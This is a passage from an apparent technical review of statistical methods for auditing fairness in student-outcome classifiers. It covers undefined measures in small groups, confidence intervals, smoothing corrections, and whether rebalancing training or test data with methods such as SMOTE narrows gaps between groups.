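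The problem is small when base rates are similar. In Dang and colleagues' test data, 69% of women's submissions and 72% of men's were successful. Even in the invented cohort, where the base rates differ by 17.5 points, the two standard errors for fail recall are nearly equal, at 0.055 and 0.056, because the groups are similar in size.

Atif and Giudici also shuffle group labels, but they do so to account for unequal group sizes. In their simulations, group imbalance could make the less fair of two decision processes look fairer in a simple comparison, but their test still distinguished the two correctly. Auditors should check the base rates before relying on the same method in other data.

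### Measures that have no value

In a very small group, some measures may be undefined. Fail recall divides by the number of failing students, so it is undefined if nobody in the group fails. If 10% of students fail, a random group of ten has a 35% chance of containing no failing students. At a fail rate of 32%, the chance is 2%. Fail precision is undefined in a group of any size if the classifier predicts that everyone in it will pass.

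*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counts how many confusion matrices leave each measure undefined. A group of n students has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible matrices, or 286 for ten students.

| Measure | Matrices that leave it undefined | Number for ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, predicted pass rate | 0 | 0 |
| F1, written as 2a/(2a + b + c) | 1 | 1 |
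| Recall or precision for one class | n + 1 | 11 |
| Matthews coefficient | 4n | 40 |
| F1, calculated from precision and recall | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 66 |

The two versions of F1 are the same measure, but the first avoids most divisions by zero. Some matrices are much more likely than others, so these counts are not probabilities.

How software handles an undefined value can change an audit's result. By default, scikit-learn gives a warning and substitutes zero. If one group has no failing students and the other has a fail recall of 0.60, an audit that ignores the warning would report a gap of 0.60. If the classifier flags nobody in either group, fail precision would be set to zero in both, and the audit would report no gap. It is safer to report that the measure could not be calculated and give the counts.

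### Are accuracy and statistical parity the most reliable measures?

Brzezinski and colleagues generated all 553,270,671 possible pairs of group confusion matrices for 56 people in total. They calculated six gaps between the groups for each pair and compared the distributions of these gaps at different class ratios and group sizes. With pass as the positive class, the gaps are in accuracy, predicted pass rate, pass recall, fail recall, pass precision and fail precision. The table gives the results for the eight properties they considered.

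| Property | Accuracy and predicted pass rate | Pass recall and fail recall | Pass precision and fail precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every class ratio | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at every ratio of group sizes | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Many possible values at every ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Gaps in favour of either group equally common | Yes | Yes | No |
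| Same distribution if the two class shares swap | Yes | No | No |
| Same distribution if the two group shares swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance of a zero gap almost constant | Yes | No | No |
| When undefined | A group is empty | Nobody in a group has that outcome | Nobody in a group has that prediction |

The gap in fail recall has the fewest possible values at the most extreme ratio, where only two of the 56 people fail. If each group has one of them, each group's fail recall is either 0 or 1, so the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. Accuracy can still take many values because it includes everyone.

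Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six common types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, with 50 random splits at each ratio. The gaps in accuracy and predicted positive rate were again the most stable. Recall gaps became unstable when the relevant class was rare, and precision gaps were the least stable. They conclude that accuracy equality and statistical parity are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data.

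That conclusion does not follow for an audit, partly because it rests on the assumption that all matrices are equally likely. Swapping the correct and incorrect predictions turns any matrix into another on the list, so nearly half describe classifiers that are wrong more often than right. The assumption also makes every fail recall from 0 to 1 equally likely, whether a group has ten failing students or ten thousand, and makes the two groups' recalls unrelated. The distributions therefore show which gaps are possible, but not how far an estimated gap is likely to be from the true one.

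Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but they argue that what counts as a "good enough" classifier differs between applications, and that even a useful one can temporarily make mostly wrong predictions when the data change. They also say that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined.

The trial on real data avoids this assumption, but women and men had the same base rate in every sample, so it could not show the gaps in accuracy and predicted pass rate that unequal base rates produce on their own. In the invented cohort, the accuracy gap is 0.0525 (margin 0.051) and the gap in predicted pass rate is 0.0875 (margin 0.056), so both would be statistically significant. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident of these gaps.

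Poor classifiers may also explain some of the stability in the trial. When 1% of people had high incomes, a sample contained 11 of them, about four of whom were in the test set. The average AUROC was 0.519 for logistic regression. For the k-nearest neighbours method, which classifies people by their resemblance to others, it was 0.500 with no variation across the 50 splits, as it would be if the method had given everyone the same prediction. With equal base rates, a constant classifier has almost no gap in accuracy between groups and none in predicted rates.

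A stable measure can also be worse at detecting a real problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students both have a 10% fail rate and a pass recall of 0.90, but the classifier finds 60% of the failing students in one group and 40% in the other.

| Measure | True gap | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail recall | 0.20 | 0.069 | 82% |
| Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.016 | 25% |
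| Predicted pass rate | 0.02 | 0.016 | 25% |

Accuracy and the predicted pass rate have much smaller standard errors than fail recall because they are computed from all 2,000 students. But 90% of those students pass, and the classifier treats passing students the same way in both groups, so including them dilutes the difference among those who fail. Fail recall is therefore much more likely to reveal the gap.

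Brzezinski and colleagues' advice is more convincing as a warning about recall and precision in very small samples. An auditor with two failing students per group should not draw conclusions from fail recall, but switching to accuracy would not make up for having so few failing students.

### Borrowing information from a larger group

Briscoe and colleagues use the term "sample-size-induced bias" for the way scores shift and spread out in small groups. For example, a group of four students can have an accuracy of exactly 0.75, but the nearest possible scores for a group of five are 0.6 and 0.8. The word "bias" is a little misleading for recall, because a group's fail recall is correct on average over many samples, as long as each has at least one failing student. The main problem is how widely fail recall varies from sample to sample.

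Briscoe and colleagues offer a test and a correction. The test, called MATCH, measures how unusual a small group's score would be if the group had the same rates as a larger reference group. Suppose the reference is group A, with a fail recall of 0.60, and the classifier finds four of the ten failing students in a small group. If the small group's true recall were also 0.60, the classifier would find four or fewer about 17% of the time, so the low score is not strong evidence of a difference. This example is simplified, since MATCH also allows for chance in the number of failing students. MATCH treats the reference rates as exact, and Briscoe and colleagues suggest that future work should account for the uncertainty in those rates.

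The correction, Cross-Prior Smoothing, adds imaginary students to the small group, distributed across the four cells in the same proportions as the reference group. It then scales the total back to the group's original size. A constant, λ, sets the number of students added. Briscoe and colleagues found that values of 5, 10 and 20 worked well, and they recommend a reference group of at least 100.

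The evaluation used groups from COMPAS and from US census data on income, with random samples of 5 to 150 people from each group, repeated a million times for every sample size. For all 15 measures tested, the smoothed scores were closer than the raw ones to the full group's score, as measured by mean squared error.

That is good evidence that the correction improves estimates of a group's score. But an audit measures the difference between groups, and smoothing pulls the small group's score towards the reference group's. If the small group above has 25 students, setting λ to 10 adds 7.5 passing and 2.5 failing students in A's proportions. The classifier finds 1.5 of the added failing students, so fail recall rises from 4/10 to 5.5/12.5, or 0.44. The gap between the groups falls from 0.20 to 0.16, or to 0.13 if λ is 20.

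Smoothing would shrink the gap in the same way even if the classifier really found only 40% of the failing students in the small group. It builds in some of the equality the audit is supposed to test, and its effect is strongest in the groups with the least data. Briscoe and colleagues note that the correction lowers variance but pulls estimates towards the reference group. An auditor who uses smoothing should also report the raw counts.

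### Confidence intervals for small groups

In *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (*Journal of Learning Analytics*, 2026), Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi recommend confidence intervals over single values or p-values alone. They simulated groups with the same true error rates. In one setting, they compared a group of ten with 990 others, with a true AUROC of 0.6 for both groups. When 10% of cases were positive, the small group had only one positive member, and the middle 90% of AUROC gaps ranged from −0.56 to 0.40. When 40% were positive, the range was −0.23 to 0.29.

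Chance can also make a small group look worse served more often than better served. With a true AUROC of 0.9 and 10% positives, the gap ranged from −0.34 to 0.12. A group's AUROC cannot exceed 1, so an estimate can fall much further below the true value than it can rise above it.

For measures that are proportions, such as recall, Choi and colleagues recommend Newcombe's hybrid score method. It calculates a Wilson interval for each group, which is more accurate in small samples than the simple margin of error and never extends below 0 or above 1. It then combines the distances from each group's estimate to the ends of its interval. In Le Quy and colleagues' worked example, the classifier found six of ten failing women and five of ten failing men. The gap of 0.10 has a Newcombe interval of −0.29 to 0.45, so an auditor can conclude almost nothing from it about which sex the classifier serves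 better.

Choi and colleagues demonstrate the method on records of 3,630 students who had either graduated or dropped out. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. The model wrongly predicted that 67.9% of the women who dropped out would graduate, compared with 61.6% of the men. The gap was 6.3 percentage points, with an interval of −2.8 to 15.3. This result is compatible with no difference, but also with a 15-point disadvantage for women. The test set had roughly 210 dropouts of each sex. Detecting a true gap of 6.3 points with 80% power would take about 900 of each.

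For AUROC, they recommend bootstrapping with a correction for skew. The women's AUROC was 0.032 higher than the men's, with a published interval of −0.004 to 0.069. That interval is probably too narrow, because Choi and colleagues drew 3,630 students for each resample, the size of the full dataset, although the test set had only about 1,090. A standard approximation for a test set of that size gives an interval of about −0.03 to 0.10. Each resample should be the same size as the data used to calculate the original measure. If students have several records each, the auditor should resample students, as Dang and colleagues did.

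Choi and colleagues also suggest bootstrapping when an auditor cannot collect more data. Bootstrapping can describe the uncertainty in a moderately small group, but it is unreliable in a tiny one. If a group has five failing students and the classifier correctly identifies all of them, every resample that contains a failing student has a fail recall of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0.57 to 1. If a group of ten has only one failing student, more than a third of the resamples will have none, and fail recall will be undefined in those resamples.

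More data would help, but Choi and colleagues warn that collecting it can expose marginalised students to more surveillance. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions. Another option is to pool several years at one college, though pass rates can change sharply between cohorts, as they did across the computing course's four cohorts. An auditor should therefore compare the recalls within each year before pooling the years.

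## Does rebalancing the data make the audit more reliable?

A college can rebalance its training data or its test data, usually by making passes and fails equally common (a 1:1 ratio). Rebalancing the training data changes the classifier, while rebalancing the test data changes only the audit's figures, which then describe a group with a different pass rate from the college's actual students.

### What a balanced test set hides

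The classifier for the invented cohort finds 90% of the passes and 60% of the fails in both groups. Suppose the auditor drops 300 of A's passing students and 60 of B's at random, so that each group has as many passes as fails. The recalls stay the same, apart from chance variation, but most other measures change. If the auditor instead drops 360 passing students at random from the whole cohort, regardless of group, the cohort is balanced but the groups are not. Passing students would make up about 58.5% of those left in A and 38.9% of those left in B.

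| | Original mix, A and B | Each group balanced, A and B | Only the whole cohort balanced, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pass | 0.75 and 0.575 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.585 and 0.389 |
| Accuracy | 0.825 and 0.773 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.776 and 0.717 |
| Pass precision | 0.871 and 0.753 | 0.692 and 0.692 | 0.761 and 0.589 |
| Fail precision | 0.667 and 0.816 | 0.857 and 0.857 | 0.810 and 0.904 |

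Balancing each group removes the gap in pass precision from the audit, but the college's students would still face it. In the balanced audit, one flag in seven is wrong in group A, but advisers would find that one in three is wrong.

Balancing passes and fails across the whole cohort, but not within each group, widens the gap in pass precision from 0.118 to 0.172. An auditor who assumed that this step had removed the effect of the base rates would wrongly attribute the whole gap to the classifier.

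The accuracy of 0.75 in the balanced groups is their balanced accuracy, which the auditor could have calculated from the original data without discarding 360 students. Discarding them raises the margin of error for the gap in pass recall from 0.05 to 0.07. Copying failing students until there are as many fails as passes is riskier, because the copies add no information but the usual formula counts them as new people. The margin of error for the gap in fail recall would appear to be 0.08 when it is really 0.11.

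### When is a balanced test set useful?

A balanced sample can help when each case takes a lot of work to prepare. Suppose a large college has the same pass rates as the cohort, must transcribe a student's paper file before it can run the classifier, and can transcribe only 200 files per group. A random sample would contain about 50 failing students from A and 85 from B, and the gap in fail recall would have a margin of error of 0.17. Choosing 100 passing and 100 failing students from each group lowers that margin to 0.14, while the margin for pass recall rises only from 0.07 to 0.08.

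The auditor can then restore the original mix by giving each student a weight equal to their outcome's share of the original data divided by its share of the sample. In A, passing students get a weight of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 and failing students get 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. The 90 correctly predicted passes count as 135 and the 40 wrongly predicted passes as 20, so pass precision is 135/155 = 0.871, as in the original data. In B, the weights are 1.15 and 0.85, which give a pass precision of 0.753.

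The auditor has to calculate these weights from each group's own base rate. If the auditor used the college's overall pass share of 0.68 for everyone, pass precision would be 0.827 in both groups and the gap would disappear again.

Auditors cannot sample students by outcome if they have to pay to find out each outcome. They can instead oversample students with low early marks and weight each student by the inverse of their chance of selection.

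### Four ways to rebalance training data

Suppose the college trains a model on the cohort's 680 passes and 320 fails. Random undersampling keeps all the fails and a random 320 of the passes, which leaves 640 students. Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws 360 extra fails, with replacement, from the original 320, which gives 1,360 records from the same 1,000 students.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates the 360 extra fails. It picks a failing student, finds the most similar failing students (usually five), and chooses one of them at random. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and places a new record that fraction of the way from the first student to the second. If the first submitted two assignments and logged in on 10 days, the second submitted four and logged in on 20, and the number is 0.5, the new record shows three assignments and 15 days. *Tipping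 the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that this method can produce unrealistic combinations of values, especially when some inputs are categories.

Class weights leave the data unchanged and make each error on a failing student count 2.125 times as much during training. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows that random oversampling has the same expected training objective as weighting, so the two should produce similar models given plenty of data.

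### A score of 0.50 that means 0.68

A model's estimate combines the evidence about a student with how common passing was in the training data. Balanced training sets the pass odds to 1, so the model underestimates every student's chance of passing at a college where the odds are 2.125. If p is the estimate from the balanced model, the correction is

corrected probability = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × s]

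where r is the real share of passes divided by their share of the training data, here 0.68/0.50 = 1.36, and s is the same ratio for fails, 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. This amounts to multiplying the odds by 2.125.

| Score after 1:1 training | Chance of passing at the original ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.585 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.864 |

If balancing only shifts the predicted probabilities, a balanced model with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same predictions as an ordinary model with a threshold of 0.68. The college could get the same result by moving the threshold, without removing or inventing any student records. Balancing can also distort the threshold the college has chosen. Its threshold of 0.75 treats a missed fail as three times as bad as a needless flag. If the college applies that threshold to a balanced model without correction, it corresponds to a real probability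 of passing of 0.864, which treats a missed fail as more than six times as bad.

Andersen and colleagues tested rebalancing on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data but kept the original class ratio in the test data. Rebalancing did not improve ranking, as the typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

The dataset closest to 68 to 32 covers 768 women, 34.9% of whom had diabetes. For logistic regression, AUROC stayed at about 0.84 under every method. The calibration intercept, which measures how far the predicted log-odds are off overall, moved from 0.03 to between −0.61 and −0.67. A pure shift in the odds would move it by the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, ln(1.87) = 0.63, which is close to the observed change.

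Earlier simulations gave similar results. In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that under- and oversampling improved the balance between the two recalls no more than moving the threshold did, according to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026). Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning models in 2025. In every scenario, models trained on the original data were calibrated at least as well as those trained on rebalanced data. People who develop these methods have given the problem little attention. The review searched the 76 papers in its collection and found none that used calibration to evaluate a method.

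### How bad is the damage at a ratio near 2?

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found less harm from SMOTE than these studies suggest. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models, which both combine many decision trees, on five datasets and tested them on data with the original imbalance ratio. The table gives the expected calibration error for the three datasets with ratios closest to 2.125.

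| Imbalance ratio | Original data | Class weights | SMOTE | Undersampling | SMOTE, then recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.026 |
| 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.079 | 0.011 |

The recalibration in the last column is Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the model's scores to real outcomes in data held back from training. It brought the error well below that of the original models. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing, so a college should check the recalibrated model on real students.

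The correction formula did not work after SMOTE. For gradient boosting, it raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu explains that the formula assumes the fails in the training data still look like real fails, but synthetic ones may not. There may also have been little to correct, since SMOTE had raised the error for gradient boosting by only about 0.007. Multiplying the odds by the full ratio could easily overshoot.

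Liu recommends class weights when a college needs accurate probabilities, but that advice may apply only to tree models. Liu's random forests split the data until each final branch held a single outcome, so each branch gave a probability of 0 or 1, which weighting cannot change. In logistic regression, class weights should shift the odds about as much as oversampling does.

The studies also differ on whether rebalancing improves ranking. Average AUROC in Liu's experiments rose from 0.850 to 0.867 with SMOTE, while Andersen and colleagues found a slight fall. Liu's average includes a dataset with only 34 cases of the rarer class, so the gain may not apply to data like OULAD, which has thousands of fails.

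### Does balanced training narrow the gaps between groups?

If balancing mostly moves the threshold, it can widen or narrow the gaps in recall, depending on how the groups' scores are distributed. Both happen in the three-score model. Balancing the whole cohort is like using a threshold of 0.68 for everyone. If the model can tell the groups apart, balancing passes and fails within each group is like using a threshold of 0.75 in A and 0.575 in B, because a score of 0.5 then corresponds to the group's own base rate.

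| Training data, with a threshold of 0.5 | Pass recall, A and B | Fail recall, A and B | Sum of the recall gaps | Balanced accuracy, whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 and 0.89 | 0.48 and 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Whole cohort balanced | 0.84 and 0.55 | 0.72 and 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Each group balanced | 0.84 and 0.89 | 0.72 and 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Balancing the whole cohort gives the best balanced accuracy but by far the largest gaps.

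Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, found much the same pattern in real data. They compared ordinary SMOTE with their own method, Fair Oversampling, which generates synthetic cases of the rarer class separately for women and men until both classes are the same size within each sex. They also tried reweighting, which weights people so that sex and outcome are unrelated in the training data. The table shows the average of the two recall gaps between the sexes for a support vector machine, measured on held-out data.

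| Dataset and imbalance ratio | Original data | SMOTE | Fair Oversampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 2.33 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Adult, 3.18 | 0.189 | 0.309 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| COMPAS, 1.22 | 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.035 |

On the Adult data, SMOTE raised balanced accuracy from 0.705 to 0.804 and made the gap much larger. Fair Oversampling had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.794) but a small gap. Logistic regression gave similar results.

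This is good evidence that balancing the classes alone can make a classifier less fair, and that balancing them within each group can help. It doesn't show that the invented records were necessary, because Dablain and colleagues did not compare their method with separate thresholds for women and men. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) reports that setting a threshold for each group outperformed oversampling. Separate thresholds also make the policy visible. Balancing each group's training data can have the same effect without anyone having decided on it, which is a problem for a college that would hesitate to hold two groups to different thresholds.

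Results for students are less clear. In *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, Lin and Stinar trained random forests on four education datasets. The table gives the actual pass rates and the gaps in predicted pass rate. A positive gap appears to favour men.

| Dataset | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap, original data | Gap, SMOTE | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
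| Harvard physics course, 714 students | 21.9% | 17.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Portuguese schools, Portuguese, 649 | 64.3% | 73.4% | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Portuguese schools, mathematics, 395 | 56.7% | 49.5% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Higher education, 145 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 0.03 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

SMOTE enlarged the gap in three datasets and left it unchanged in the fourth. Reweighting nearly removed it in the two Portuguese datasets, without lowering AUROC in either. The Portuguese-language data are the closest to the running example, with about 70% passes overall. (That share is 84.6% if a mark of 10 counts as a pass, so the study seems to have set the line higher.)

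For mathematics, Lin and Stinar count SMOTE among the methods that reduced bias. The ratio of predicted pass rates fell from 3.47 to 2.48, but the difference between the rates grew. The models were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.77 on the original data. The smallest dataset has only 58 women. Lin and Stinar do not report whether the test data kept their original imbalance ratio.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) used a version of SMOTE, an oversampling method, to balance student dropout data across combinations of outcome and group, but the models still systematically underestimated some outcomes.

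### Balancing women and men instead of passes and fails

Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022) reported a more optimistic result earlier, in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*. They tried 11 methods on three education tasks and tested on an untouched 20% of the data. Eight of the methods reduced ABROCA between women and men in at least two tasks. For predicting passes in OULAD, the best method lowered it from 0.041 to 0.018 and hardly changed AUROC.

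Despite the paper's title, the researchers report balancing the training data by gender. Balancing by outcome would have changed little in OULAD, since 12,362 of the 24,806 enrolments in their version were passes. The study therefore provides little evidence about class imbalance and does not contradict the studies in which SMOTE widened gaps.

The improvements are also hard to distinguish from chance. Each result seems to come from one split of the data, without a significance test. In forum post classification, the best method lowered ABROCA from 0.068 to 0.055 on about 740 test posts. In Borchers and Baker's simulations, a test set of that size would typically show an ABROCA of 0.03 to 0.04 even with no true difference.

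There is a theoretical reason to balance group sizes. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, having more people from one group in the training data is enough to create a gap, even if nothing about either group changes. But in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023) found that bias did not necessarily follow under-representation in models that identify struggling students in a university course and an educational game. They could reduce the bias by oversampling rare patterns of study behaviour, without using demographic data.

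### Did the studies test on real people?

A classifier's measured accuracy can depend on whether it is tested on real or generated records. Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, used generative models to create records that balanced the numbers of women and men, then tested classifiers on both the altered data and real records. One classifier, trained only on records that a small language model had generated from German credit data, had an accuracy of 0.772 on generated records and 0.695 on real ones.

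On real test data, adding generated or SMOTE records reduced the average recall gap from 0.084 to between 0.039 and 0.054. That test set had only 200 people, about 60 of them women, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. On the Berkeley admissions data, the gap in predicted admissions was more than twice as large with SMOTE (0.398) as with dropping some of the men (0.177). Ronval and colleagues conclude that practical recommendations need more research.

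Readers can sometimes tell from the published figures that a test set was rebalanced. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied bank data in which 1.1% of applications were fraudulent and 4.3% came from people aged 50 or over. They say they tested every model on data with this original mix. After training on data balanced by both fraud and age, their logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.76, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.77 for fraud. Those figures cannot all be right at a fraud rate of 1.1%. With that accuracy, the model would wrongly flag about 24% of honest applicants, who vastly outnumber the fraudulent ones, so precision would be about 0.03.

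The test data for that model must therefore have been roughly balanced. But the same table includes a method designed to be fair whose precision of 0.02 is consistent with the original class proportions. That method's Matthews coefficient of 0.059 looks much worse than the 0.511 for logistic regression, but the logistic regression figure would be only about 0.13 at the real fraud rate.

Yalcin and colleagues also searched for the degree of balancing that gave the best mix of fairness and accuracy. After the finer of two searches, the ratio of predicted fraud rates between older and younger people (1 means equal rates) was between 0.93 and 1.01 for all five models. This search relied on a test set of 1,000 people, of whom only about 11 would have been fraudulent and about 43 older. On 100,000 people with the original mix, the ratios were between 0.51 and 0.78.

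A similar check raises doubts about *Beyond Performance* (2025), which applied SMOTE to the two Portuguese school datasets together. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.789 and an F1 of 0.803 for its best model. If that F1 is for one class, correct predictions of that class made up about 43% of the test set and correct predictions of the other about 36%, so each class made up at least 36% of the test set. In the original data, only 230 of the 1,044 students (22%) had marks below 10. The test set could therefore have had the original mix only if the F1 is an average over both classes.
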